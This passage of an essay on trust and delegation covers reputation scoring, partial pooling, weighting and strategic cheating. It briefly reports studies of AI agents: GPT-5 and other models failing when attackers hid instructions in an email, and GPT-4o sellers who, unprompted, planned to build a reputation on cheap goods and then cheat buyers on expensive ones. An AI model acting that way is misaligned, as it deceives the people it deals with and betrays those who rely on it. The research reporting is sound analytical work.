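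His question is still useful to someone who delegates. The manager can't inspect decisions that her assistant hasn't made yet, but she can ask how he will make them. If he always gets three quotes and rings a previous customer, she learns something about how he would handle a kind of purchase he has never made before.

### What happens to agents that never stop checking?

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) tested how language models use a limited budget for checking. In Chen's game, four agents are locked in a room and can escape by submitting a password made up of the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Each agent knows the answer to only one puzzle. For the others, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

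Each round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins. Its score is the number of coins it has left if it escapes, and zero otherwise.

Three of the agents were copies of the model Chen was testing, and the fourth followed a script that determined whether its answers were right or wrong. Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with versions without that memory, and treated a drop in checking as a sign of trust. The results below are for a scripted partner that was always right, and the checks are totals for the three copies.

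| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory | Average score with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 3.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 0.86 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash never formed trust in this sense, because its small drop in checking could easily have been due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini's drop was also small, and the paper reports it as statistically significant in one place but not in another. With only five runs per model in this condition, comparisons between models are rough.

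Flash also had the lowest score in all five scenarios where the partner sometimes gave wrong answers. Only 44% of its agents survived these games, compared with 74% to 84% for the other models. Of its agents' deaths, 99% happened because nobody volunteered and 1% because of wrong passwords.

Chen built the game to make endless caution dangerous, so these deaths partly result from the rules. Most of every model's deaths, including 68% of GPT-5.1's, happened because nobody volunteered. Wrong passwords killed about 5% of GPT-5.1's agents and fewer than 1% of Flash's. If waiting had carried no risk, Flash might have looked like the safest of the six models.

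Even if Flash's three agents had always escaped, Flash would probably still have scored worst, at least with a reliable partner. The agents made 5.69 checks per game between them, which would have left them with about 2.1 coins each, well below Sonnet's 3.08. By this estimate, the coins Flash spent on checking account for a little over half of the gap between its score and GPT-5.1's, and its failures to escape account for the rest.

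Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy where inaction does harm. The results support this, but they don't show that building up trust makes an agent do well. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking much less than either Claude model did and still outscored them both with a reliable partner, because it hadn't checked much to begin with. Checking so little worked less well when the partner made mistakes, and GPT-5.4-mini then scored below both Claude models in every scenario.

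The models also responded differently to a mistake. When the partner failed in the first game and was right from then on, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed a much larger share of their checks at that partner. The two Claude models spread theirs across the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes. One agent's error can be evidence about that agent or about every agent in its position, so the reference class problem arises even in a game this simple. But the puzzles were all short sums, so ten right answers were good evidence about the eleventh. The manager's contracts vary much more, so she has to work out how well success with one kind predicts success with another.

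## How are judgements about many decisions combined into one about the agent?

Suppose the assistant has worked for the manager for a year, and she has a record of 1,000 of his decisions: 900 about scheduling, 90 about purchases and 10 about contracts. His success rates are still 99%, 95% and 70%. A colleague who might borrow him asks how far to trust him. The manager could defend an answer of 98%, 88%, 71% or 70% from the same record.

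To arrive at a figure, the trustor chooses which of the agent's decisions count, groups them into kinds, estimates his reliability in each kind, and combines the estimates using a weight for each kind. She updates the result as he makes more decisions. Computer scientists have formalised this procedure many times, mainly for online markets and for software agents that have to choose partners. Staab and Muller (2010), in *MITRA*, describe a structure that covers the best-known models: the trusting agent observes behaviour, evaluates whether it is evidence of trustworthiness, combines the evaluations into a belief, and decides whether to act on that belief. The arithmetic is usually easy, but the trustor has to judge what matters at each step, and someone who sees only the final figure can't tell what she decided.

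### Choosing which decisions count

The manager's record leaves out small choices, such as which email to answer first. If she added 10,000 of these and the assistant got 99.9% of them right, his average over all decisions would rise from 98.4% to 99.8%, though he would be no better at anything. Leaving them out reflects her judgement that they are too trivial for her colleague to learn much from.

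She also has to decide what counts as a success. If the assistant negotiates a low price from a supplier who then delivers late, the result may please the finance department but infuriate the factory. Staab and Muller point out that eBay buyers rate sellers by their own criteria, so two people can treat the same behaviour as evidence for and against a seller. Anyone who uses another person's ratings has to allow for this.

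Some failures are excusable. Suppose one of the three failed contracts fell through because the supplier suddenly went bankrupt. If the manager leaves it out, the assistant's success rate on contracts rises from 70% to 78%. This is fairer to him, but if suppliers often go bankrupt, 70% is the better forecast for his future contracts. She should also avoid counting a failure twice. If her accountant and her lawyer both complain about the same contract and she records two failures, his rate falls to 64%.

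### Grouping them into kinds

Grouping two decisions together means judging that the differences between them don't matter much. *ReputationPro*, a 2013 system for online shops, groups a seller's past sales by product category, price range and period. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017), on networks of connected devices, instead breaks tasks down into characteristics. A device that has never monitored traffic may have supplied location data and images for other tasks, so its record on those can be used to estimate how far to trust it with traffic monitoring.

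The way decisions are grouped can change the final score even if the record stays the same. If the manager put purchases and contracts in one group, the assistant's lowest success rate for any group would be 92.5%. If she instead split the contracts into software contracts, where two of four succeeded, and other contracts, where five of six did, his lowest rate would be 50%. His average over all decisions would be 98.4% either way. Narrow groups show more weaknesses, but they also contain fewer cases, so some of the apparent weaknesses will be bad luck.

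### Estimating reliability from a short record

The obvious estimate of someone's reliability is the share of past decisions that went well, but this works badly for short records. A trader who has made one honest sale would get a perfect score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, propose a different formula for online markets. After r successes and s failures, the estimated chance that the next transaction will go well is

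(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

Seven good transactions and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8, instead of 0.875. The assistant's seven good contracts and three bad ones give 8/12, or about 0.67. The formula follows from assuming, before seeing any results, that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The manager used the same assumption to work out that she would need 25 clean contracts from a new assistant. *MiniRep* (2026), which tests ways to weight the answers of AI agents that debate each other, includes the formula as a baseline.

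The formula gives a trader with no record a score of 0.5. That is too low in a market where nearly everyone is honest and too high in one full of swindlers, so a designer who adopts the formula is also choosing how to treat unknown traders.

The estimate alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) describes TRAVOS, an extension of the beta system that rates each aspect of a provider's service separately and gives each rating a confidence level, which is the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1 either way, the manager could be almost certain of the estimate for the assistant's scheduling but only about 53% confident in the one for his contracts.

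### Partial pooling

Ten contracts are weak evidence, but the manager has also seen the assistant make 990 other decisions. With partial pooling, she moves her estimate for a kind of decision part of the way from his record on that kind towards his overall rate. If he has made n decisions of the kind, her estimate is

n/(n + m) × his rate for that kind + m/(n + m) × his overall rate,

where m is a number that she has to choose or estimate. With m = 20, her estimate for contracts is

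1/3 × 0.70 + 2/3 × 0.9835 ≈ 0.89.

She would get the same result by adding 20 imaginary contracts to his record and assuming he did as well on them as he does on average. The effect on scheduling is negligible, because 900 real decisions far outweigh 20 imaginary ones. Actuaries use the same kind of weighting to set premiums for groups with short claims histories.

The documentation for Stan, a program for statistical modelling, illustrates the method with 18 baseball players. In their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season, their success rates ranged from 0.156 to 0.400. Judging each player only by his own rate would be no pooling, and giving every player the group's average of about 0.27 would be complete pooling. Over the rest of the season, the rates ranged from 0.200 to 0.346. Roberto Clemente, who had the best start, fell from 0.400 to 0.346, while Thurman Munson, who had one of the worst,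 rose from 0.178 to 0.316. The players differed in ability, but by less than their first results suggested.

How much the manager should pool results from different kinds of decision depends on how similar the assistant's success rates are across them. In the standard model, m is the average of p(1 − p) over the kinds divided by the variance of p between kinds, where p is the true success rate for a kind. If the assistant were equally good at everything, the variance would be zero and m would be infinite, so the manager should ignore which kind of decision she was dealing with. If his skill at one kind were a very poor guide to his skill at another, m would be small.

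| m | Estimate for contracts |
|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.97 |
| infinite (complete pooling) | 0.98 |

The break-even probability for a large contract is about 0.96, so the choice of m alone can determine whether the assistant seems good enough to negotiate one.

For him, m = 20 is probably too high. It implies that his true rate for a typical kind of decision is within about three percentage points of his overall rate of 0.9835. If this were right, he would have had less than a 1% chance of failing at three or more contracts out of ten. More likely, contracts require skills that scheduling doesn't. In Stan's example, the program estimates the amount of pooling from the differences between the 18 players. The manager has only three kinds of decision to compare, so she might do better to look at how much previous assistants varied from one kind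 to another.

She also has to choose what to pool towards. The overall rate of 0.9835 mostly reflects scheduling. If she pooled towards the simple average of his three rates, 0.88, her estimate for contracts would be 0.82. She could also pool towards other assistants' success rate at contracts, and if that rate was 0.80, her estimate would be 0.77. This may be the best forecast of the three, but he could fairly complain that she was judging him by other people's work.

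Some published trust models pool experience in a related way. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) describes HABIT, which links a model of how a trustee treats a particular trustor to a model of how the trustee behaves in general. This lets someone with little experience of a trustee draw on the experience of others.

### Weighting the kinds

The manager now has an estimate for each kind of decision, and for simplicity she uses the success rates without pooling. A badly scheduled meeting costs her $10, a bad purchase $200 and a bad contract $50,000. The scores below differ only in how she weights and combines the three rates.

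| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision counts equally | 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.70 | 98.4% |
| Every kind counts equally | (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.70)/3 | 88% |
| Decisions count in proportion to possible loss | (9,000 × 0.99 + 18,000 × 0.95 + 500,000 × 0.70)/527,000 | 71% |
| Only the worst kind counts | the lowest of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 | 70% |
| Trust profile | none | 99%, 95% and 70% |

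Contracts explain most of the difference. They account for 1% of the assistant's decisions but about 95% of the money he could lose, so they hardly affect the plain average but almost completely determine the average weighted by possible loss.

Each of these figures is valid. The plain average is the chance that a decision picked at random from his usual work goes well. The average weighted by loss is the expected share of the money at risk that is in decisions he gets right, which is closer to what an insurer would want to know. The worst rate suits someone who doesn't know which of the three kinds of decision he will face next and wants a figure he will at least match. The manager could also weight decisions by what she stands to gain, which would give a score of 85%. Her choice depends on whether she cares most about how often he is right, how much his mistakes cost or how much his successes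 are worth.

Jøsang and Ismail give an example of what can happen when small transactions count as much as large ones. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings because they had made honest sales and rated each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious and withdrew just before paying.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. Suppose a $1,000 sale counts as one success in their formula and a $10 sale as one-hundredth. A seller with 100 honest $10 sales would then have a rating of 0.67. If every sale counted equally, it would be 0.99. The lower rating is a better guide for someone buying an expensive painting, but it is too low for someone who wants another $10 item.

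Weighting by value doesn't stop friends from inflating each other's ratings, so a system can also weight ratings by who gives them. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a user's reputation is the weighted average of the ratings from their peers. If the manager rates the assistant at 0.7, a colleague rates him at 0.9, and the manager's rating has three times the weight, his score is 0.75. Jøsang and Ismail set these weights by the raters' own reputations, so trust in the assistant depends on trust in the people who rate him.

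### Combining the kinds into one score

If the manager averages the rates, good work of one kind can make up for bad work of another. If the manager uses only the worst rate, it can't, so the assistant gains nothing by improving at scheduling. Some systems combine the two methods.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents that use tools such as flight-booking systems from 0 to 100 on each of ten aspects of their work, then takes a weighted average to give each agent one overall score. The largest weights, 0.15 each, go to whether the user's instructions survived intact and whether the tools returned correct results, because an error in either invalidates everything that follows. The smallest, 0.06, goes to execution integrity, which measures whether the agent followed the expected steps.

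An agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would average 92 in AgentAudit, which would hide a serious failure. AgentAudit therefore caps the total at 30 if an agent scores 29.9 or less on security, execution integrity or tool faithfulness (whether it accurately reports what its tools returned).

This cap makes clear that some failures are unforgivable, but it has odd effects. An agent that scores 30 for security and 100 for everything else gets a total of 94.4, but if its security score drops to 29.9, its total drops to 30. The failures that trigger the cap also fit poorly with the weights. Execution integrity has the lowest weight but can trigger the cap, while failing to preserve the user's instructions does not, so an agent that scores 0 for that and 100 for everything else would get 85. Nag and colleagues say that the weights still need calibrating against evidence.

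They also average each model's totals over nine tasks, without a further cap. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 80.6. It scored at least 90 on seven tasks and exactly 30 on the other two, in which an attacker hid instructions in an email or the user tried to talk the model out of its safety rules. The cap prevents a good average from hiding a critical failure within a task, but the average over tasks partly hides it again. (They ran each task only once per model, so the individual scores are rough.)

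### Marsh's model

One of the earliest computer models of trust also uses the combined judgement to assess the next decision. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, distinguishes three levels of trust:

- basic trust, which is how trusting an agent x is in general
- general trust, which is how far x trusts a particular agent y, with no situation in mind
- situational trust, which is how far x trusts y in a particular situation α

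Marsh's general trust corresponds roughly to two-place trust, and his situational trust to three-place trust. All three of his types of trust range from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He excludes +1, which would mean blind trust, because he thinks trust requires some consideration of the other agent and blind trust involves none.

He calculates situational trust as

T(y, α) = U(α) × I(α) × T̂(y).

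U is the utility of the situation to x, from −1 to 1, and I is the situation's importance, from 0 to 1. T̂ is x's estimate of general trust in y, based on similar past situations. An optimist takes the highest value from those situations, a pessimist takes the lowest, and a realist takes the mean.

Suppose the manager is deciding whether to let the assistant hire a temporary worker, and she treats his three success rates as her past values. T̂ is 0.99 if she is an optimist, 0.70 if she is a pessimist and 0.88 if she is a realist. With a utility of 0.5 and an importance of 0.8, a realist's situational trust is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.35. She cooperates if this is above a threshold, which Marsh sets at

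perceived risk/(perceived competence + T̂) × I(α).

If she puts the risk at 0.4 and his competence at 0.8, the threshold is about 0.19, and she lets him do the hiring.

The value judgement is unusually easy to see here because Marsh names the temperament behind each way of combining the evidence. The formula has serious problems, several of which Marsh points out. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so complete distrust in a situation with a utility of −1 can produce strong situational trust. Adding trust and competence in the threshold can also give nonsensical results when trust is negative. Importance multiplies both situational trust and the threshold, so it cancels out whenever it is above zero and doesn't affect the decision. Marsh also gives a version for urgent jobs in which greater importance lowers the threshold, so importance does affect the decision.

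The 0.35 includes how much the manager would like the outcome, so it isn't a chance of success either. Marsh presented the model as a tool for discussion and wrote that "we would prefer to be obviously wrong rather than imprecise". The model did well by that standard, because anyone can check the formula and find its faults.

### Keeping a profile instead

The manager could also skip the last step and give her colleague a trust profile: 99% for scheduling, 95% for purchases and 70% for contracts, with the number of cases behind each. The colleague can then apply her own weights. If half of the decisions she plans to delegate are about scheduling and half are purchases, she should expect the assistant to get 97% of them right. She couldn't work this out from any of the single scores. (What it costs to act on a single score is a separate matter.)

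*ReputationPro* (2013) does something similar for online sellers. A buyer can ask how a seller has done with a certain type of product in a certain price range. If all of a seller's honest sales were cheap ones, someone considering an expensive painting would see that.

Several recent proposals for AI also favour profiles. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) leaves an agent's benchmark score unchanged and reports four findings beside it: whether the grader can reproduce the score, whether the agent did the work or found a shortcut, whether it falsely claimed success, and whether it gets a similar score when it repeats the task. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, recommend a "multidimensional trust profile instead of a single trust score". Their five dimensions cover the identity and abilities of participants, their authority to act,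 the information they use, how they reach joint decisions, and how they settle payment and responsibility. The reason for using a profile is that a single score doesn't show which part of the network is weak, and this applies equally to a single agent.

Nag and colleagues' results support this. The Indian model Sarvam 105B averaged 57.6 and Meta's Llama 3.3 averaged 45.7, both well below GPT-5. Sarvam mostly failed by carrying out malicious instructions that it had understood, while Llama more often failed to do the task at all. Someone choosing between them would need to know how each one fails, which AgentAudit reports separately from the total.

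A profile still involves most of the earlier judgements. The manager has chosen the three kinds of decision and decided what counts as success. If she listed 50 kinds, her colleague would again have to assess him almost case by case.

### Updating the judgement

An agent may improve or grow careless, so old decisions can be a poor guide to new ones. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies its totals of past successes and failures by λ. If λ is 1, all results count equally, and if λ is 0, only the latest counts.

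With λ = 0.8, the assistant's rating depends on the order of his contracts. It is 0.77 if his three failures came before his seven successes, and 0.47 if they came after. Without forgetting, it is 0.67 in either order. The manager might prefer 0.77 for someone who has learned from his mistakes, but with only ten contracts the order could be luck.

She may also want to react more strongly to failures than to successes. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016) reports six patterns of trust that the computer scientists Jonker and Treur distinguished. Trust can be blindly positive, blindly negative, slow to change in both directions, fast to change in both directions, slow to rise and fast to fall, or fast to rise and slow to fall. Trust that rises slowly and falls fast makes sense for large contracts, where one failure wipes out the gains from 25 successes.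 For scheduling, where a success gains twice as much as a failure loses, the same pattern would lead her to take back work that he does well.

Fast forgetting also limits how much trust an assistant can earn. With λ = 0.8, even an endless run of successes never counts for more than five, so the highest possible rating is 6/7, or about 0.86, which is below the 0.96 needed for large contracts. For an assistant to qualify, the manager would have to set λ above about 0.96, but she would then be slow to notice if a good negotiator had become a bad one.

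## What does a judgement about the whole agent lose, and when is the loss acceptable?

Suppose the manager's colleague borrows the assistant for a year and has the same mix of work for him: 900 scheduling decisions, 90 purchases and 10 large contracts. All she knows about him is that he gets 98.4% of his decisions right. This is above the break-even probability for every kind of decision, including the 96% that contracts require, so she leaves everything to him. On average, she can expect:

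- scheduling: 900 × $19.70 = $17,730
- purchases: 90 × $37.50 = $3,375
- contracts: 10 × −$13,600 = −$136,000

Together these come to a loss of $114,895. She would break even if she left him nothing, and gain $21,105 if she left him everything except the contracts.

The other scores the manager could have given her lead to different results. The table assumes that the colleague treats the score as his chance of success at any decision.

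| What the colleague hears | What she leaves to him | Average result for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 98.4% | everything | −$114,895 |
| 88% | scheduling and purchases | +$21,105 |
| 70% or 71% | scheduling | +$17,730 |
| "Don't trust him" | nothing | $0 |
| The full trust profile | scheduling and purchases | +$21,105 |

The 88% score leads to the same decisions as the profile, although he doesn't succeed 88% of the time at anything. It happens to fall between the 80% that purchases require and the 96% that contracts require. An inaccurate score does no harm if, for each kind of decision, it is on the same side of the break-even probability as his true success rate.

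If the colleague had to trust him with everything or nothing, she should trust him with nothing, and she would give up $21,105 a year. A manager who takes back all of an assistant's work after one disastrous contract makes the same kind of sacrifice.

Health economists face a similar choice when a health service could pay for a treatment for all patients or only for some. In a thesis, Espinoza uses the term "static value" for what a health service gains by making different decisions for different groups on the evidence it already has. For the assistant, the static value of separating contracts from everything else is $21,105 a year. Averages can hide very large differences in medicine too. *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* gives the example of two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. The extra cost per unit of benefit from the more expensive drug varied up to 16-fold with the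 patient's age and the location of the damage.

### Losses within one subject

An agent can be reliable enough for some decisions on a subject and not for others, so separating subjects doesn't remove the problem. Suppose it rains on only 60%, rather than 70%, of the days when the forecaster Alice says 75%, and everything else about her stays the same. The overall chance of rain is then about 37%.

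Suppose the trustor will face bets on rain whose break-even probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. She makes an average of 0.067 per bet if she decides for herself and 0.102 if she leaves the bets to Alice. Judged by this average, Alice deserves her trust on rain.

But consider only the bets with break-even probabilities, t, between 0.37 and 0.75. The trustor would refuse them all and make nothing. Alice accepts them when she says 75% or 100%, and the average result is

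1/15 × (1 − t) + 1/3 × (0.6 − t) = 0.267 − 0.4t.

This is negative when t is above 2/3, so the trustor does worse by delegating any bet with a break-even probability between 2/3 and 3/4. At 0.72, for example, she loses 0.021 per bet.

Whether this matters depends on which bets she faces. If they are evenly spread, only one in twelve falls in the bad range, and keeping those for herself would raise her average only from 0.102 to 0.103. If she faces the same decision every morning, with a break-even probability of 0.72, the average over all bets is no use to her. By the scores Herrmann and colleagues propose, a person should therefore delegate to Alice if their bets are evenly spread, but not if they always bet at 0.72.

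### When the mix of decisions changes

An agent's average score reflects the mix of work it did in the past. If the assistant's new job is 40% scheduling, 40% purchases and 20% contracts, his average success rate will fall from 98.4% to 91.6%, although he is no worse at any of the three. A good average often leads to this kind of change, because people who do well get promoted to harder decisions.

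Differences in the mix of decisions can also reverse a comparison, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose a second assistant succeeds at 99.5% of scheduling, 97% of purchases and 80% of contracts. He is better than the first at all three. But if half of his decisions are scheduling, 30% are purchases and 20% are contracts, his average is about 95%, and he looks worse overall.

Delegation can also change the mix of decisions, because an agent with greater reach than the trustor will face decisions that she never did. A score based on her old decisions is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the new ones.

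Contracts have so little effect on the assistant's average that it would still be 97.7% if he had failed at all ten. The colleague could leave everything to him without losing money only if contracts made up less than about one decision in 640. At that rate, his average would be 98.6%. His score therefore differs by only a quarter of a percentage point between a year in which she breaks even and a year in which she loses about $115,000.

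A colleague who demands more reliability when the stakes are higher can still have this problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which discusses how AI agents should hand tasks to one another, distinguishes an agent's public reputation from the threshold each delegator sets. It warns that an agent with a high overall reputation may still fall short of the threshold for a particular high-stakes task. The warning is correct, but the delegator can't detect the shortfall by comparing the agent's overall reputation with the threshold. The colleague set the right threshold for contracts, 96%, but compared it with the assistant's average, which passed.

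### Building a reputation in order to exploit it

Someone who knows how a reputation score works can choose his behaviour to suit it. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) describes a seller who makes five honest sales worth 700 each and then cheats on a sixth worth 2,000. If each sale changes his reputation by the same amount, he ends up with a better reputation than he started with. If he normally keeps a quarter of the price as profit, the honest sales earn him 875 in total, and the dishonest one earns him 2,000 because he delivers nothing. The paper's remedy is to lower his reputation more when he cheats on a larger sale.

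Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested how well such remedies work. They simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. Of the sellers, 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random half the time, and 250 followed a cheating strategy. In one strategy, sellers cheated on large sales and were honest on small ones, making enough honest sales to look respectable. Sellers could also combine this with other tactics, such as replacing an account once it had a bad reputation.

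They tried five ways of choosing sellers. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. In the beta system, TRAVOS, and a system by Yu and Singh, buyers can also learn from each other. The fifth, Basic Trunits, requires a seller to put up "trust units" in proportion to the value of each sale. He gets them back, plus a few more, if he is honest and loses them if he cheats. The table gives a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's.

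| System | Cheating at random | Cheating on large sales only | Combining tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 6,765% |
| Beta | 63% | 126% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 578% |

TRAVOS did better than the beta system against random cheats and much worse against sellers who cheated only on large sales. Kerr and Cohen think this is partly because a TRAVOS buyer who has enough experience of a seller ignores other buyers' warnings, so a long record of good service made these buyers easier to cheat.

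Basic Trunits made cheating on large sales unprofitable, because a few honest sales of cheap goods don't earn a seller enough units to back an expensive sale. But it gave new accounts some free units, so sellers could cheat, abandon the account and open another. Cheats made up two-thirds of the sellers, more than in most real markets. On the other hand, Kerr and Cohen assumed that buyers always reported honestly, and they didn't look for the most profitable version of each strategy, so real cheats might do even better against these systems.

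Weighting by value also misses sellers who are honest about one type of product but cheat on another at the same price. *ReputationPro* treats cheating on large sales as one example of a wider problem, where a seller's reputation comes from sales that differ from the one it is used to judge.

Cheats can also behave well until they are trusted, misbehave for a while, and then behave well again (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025, *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*). Reputation systems often misclassify the bad periods as temporary errors. Of the 32 systems whose defences Wu and Konstantinidis compare, only nine address this tactic.

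Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, looked for similar behaviour in a market where an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, played all the buyers and sellers. Nobody told the sellers to cheat. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, 23% of the answers showed an intention to build a reputation on cheap goods and exploit it on expensive ones. Every seller planned to cheat just before leaving the market, when a bad reputation would no longer matter. These findings concern plans rather than actual sales, and the market had only two price levels, which may have made cheating on the expensive goods less attractive.

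There is some evidence that people do this too. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. An approaching exit gives anyone less reason to protect their reputation, as it does for Hardin's assistant in the week before he retires, though some of the sellers may have left because of the bad feedback.

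Lei and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't depend on the seller's past. A seller could stake $8 on the claim that a product was high-quality. A buyer who doubted the claim could pay $1 to challenge it, and received the $8 if the claim was false. The seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product. Passing off a low-quality one earned $6 if the buyer didn't challenge the claim and lost $2 if the buyer did. If q is the chance of a challenge, cheating earns 6 − 8q dollars on average, which is more than honesty earns only when q is below 1/4.

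With this option, the average number of counterfeit sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0, even though buyers bought more. Counterfeits fell from about 13% of all sales to 3%, and sellers' profits rose by about a third. When the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, stakes made little difference, with 8.0 counterfeit sales per run compared with 9.8 without them. Each condition had only five runs and the results varied a lot between them, so that difference could easily be chance.

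The stake works because it covers one sale, so the buyer doesn't have to infer from a hundred honest sales that the next will be honest too. A firm can similarly require a second signature on large contracts, however well the assistant has handled everything else.

### Why a rougher judgement can be more accurate

These failures all seem to be reasons to divide an agent's decisions into more kinds, but doing so has a drawback. Jehiel and Mohlin (2025), in *Categorization in Games*, describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Broad categories give biased estimates because they combine cases that differ, while narrow ones give estimates that depend too much on luck.

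A simple calculation shows where the balance lies for the assistant. Suppose his true success rate for some kind of decision is p, and the manager has seen n decisions of that kind. If she estimates p from those decisions alone, her average squared error is p(1 − p)/n. If she uses his success rate for a broader group, q, and knows it accurately, her squared error is (p − q)². His record on the narrower kind is the better guide when

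n > p(1 − p)/(p − q)².

For contracts, p is 0.70 and his overall rate, q, is 0.9835, so three contracts are enough. For purchases, where p is 0.95, she needs 43. Now suppose that he succeeds at 68% of contracts with new suppliers, compared with 70% of all contracts. She would need more than 544 contracts with new suppliers before their record alone gave her a better estimate than the 70%. At ten a year, that would take over half a century. (She doesn't know p in advance, so she has to judge roughly how different the two rates might be. Partial pooling lets her use some of both.)

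In *Optimal categorization*, Mohlin (2014) derives the category size that gives the most accurate predictions. Categories should be broader when outcomes are more random, and narrower when there is more data, when the cases inside them really differ, or when those cases come up often. In *Categorization and Coordination*, Daskalova and Vriend likewise find that broad categories can be best for someone with few past experiences.

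However, a trustor needs accurate predictions most where the stakes are high. By Mohlin's reasoning, rare cases tend to belong in broad categories, and in Jehiel and Mohlin's model, people combine rarely observed situations with others unless they seem too different. Someone who did this without considering the stakes might group ten contracts with 90 purchases, which would be an expensive mistake because a small error in estimating the agent's success at contracts matters far more than a large error about scheduling.

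Al-Najjar and Pai (2014) show that a cautious decision maker may choose a coarser rule as the stakes rise. With limited data, a detailed rule may fit coincidences in the record, and acting on them does more harm when the stakes are higher. For example, if the assistant has handled two contracts in euros perfectly, the manager should be slower to trust him with the next one if it could bankrupt the firm.

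*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) addresses the same trade-off in software that decides how to handle each input. It recommends choosing groups so that expected losses vary as little as possible within each one. This is stricter than necessary for deciding whether to delegate. Scheduling and purchases differ a good deal, but the colleague can safely group them because she should leave both to the assistant.

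### When to divide further

This suggests a rule for when to divide a kind of decision into smaller kinds. Let v be the average gain from leaving a decision of some smaller kind to the agent, compared with making it oneself, and let w be that kind's share of the decisions. If the trustor doesn't divide, she must delegate all N decisions or none, and the better choice is worth

N × max(0, Σ wv).

If she does divide, she can delegate the kinds with a positive v and keep the others, which is worth

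N × Σ w max(0, v).

The second figure is never lower than the first. The two are equal when every v is positive or every v is negative, because dividing then doesn't change what she does. She should divide only if it would change at least one verdict and the difference between the two figures outweighs the work of telling the kinds apart and assessing the agent on each.

Applied to the assistant, the rule gives these results:

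- Separating contracts from everything else is worth $21,105 a year, since the colleague would otherwise leave him nothing.
- Separating scheduling from purchases is worth nothing, because she should leave him both.
- If six of next year's purchases are expensive equipment, where a mistake costs $2,000, she would lose $52.50 on each by delegating. Keeping them for herself saves $315, which is worth doing if it takes her less than about five hours to identify them and make a note of the exception.

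The colleague can therefore simply trust him, except with contracts and expensive equipment, without keeping his full profile in mind. This simpler view tells her less than three percentages would, but it leads to the same decisions as long as her work stays the same.

The rule doesn't require strong statistical evidence that two kinds differ. Suppose she also has ten minor contracts a year, four of them for software. Each could gain her $2,000 or lose her $4,000. In the past, the assistant succeeded at two of four software contracts and five of six others. If he were equally good at both, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction a third of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant.

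Suppose she guesses that half of the gap is luck and moves both estimates halfway towards 70%, to 60% for software and 77% for the rest. She then gains $2,000 on average if she leaves him all ten contracts, and $3,600 if she keeps the software contracts. If she thinks more than five-sixths of the gap is luck, his estimated rate for software rises above the 67% he needs, and she should leave him those contracts too. Otherwise she should keep them. *Addressing Subgroup Specific Treatment Effects to Avoid Inefficient Care*, a simulation study, supports this approach. It found that when patient groups are known to differ, health services make worse funding decisions if they ignore the groups or let statistical tests decide whether to separate them.

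Sometimes the trustor would have to collect new evidence before she could divide her judgement about the agent. In *The Value of Heterogeneity for Cost-Effectiveness Subgroup Analysis*, Espinoza, Manca and colleagues (2014) count the value of this evidence separately from the value of using what is already known. In *Uncertainty In Precision Medicine*, Rothery, Alarid Escudero and colleagues (2025) use similar calculations to find which facts about patients are worth collecting.

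The colleague could do the same for large contracts that only renew an existing agreement. Suppose she thinks the assistant is equally likely to succeed at 99% of these or at 90%. Leaving him a renewal gains her $1,480 on average if the rate is 99% and loses her $3,200 on average if it is 90%, so without more evidence she should handle renewals herself. If she could find out the rate, she would delegate only if it was 99%, for an average gain of $740 per renewal across the two possibilities. With one renewal a year for the next five years, she should pay up to $3,700 to find out.

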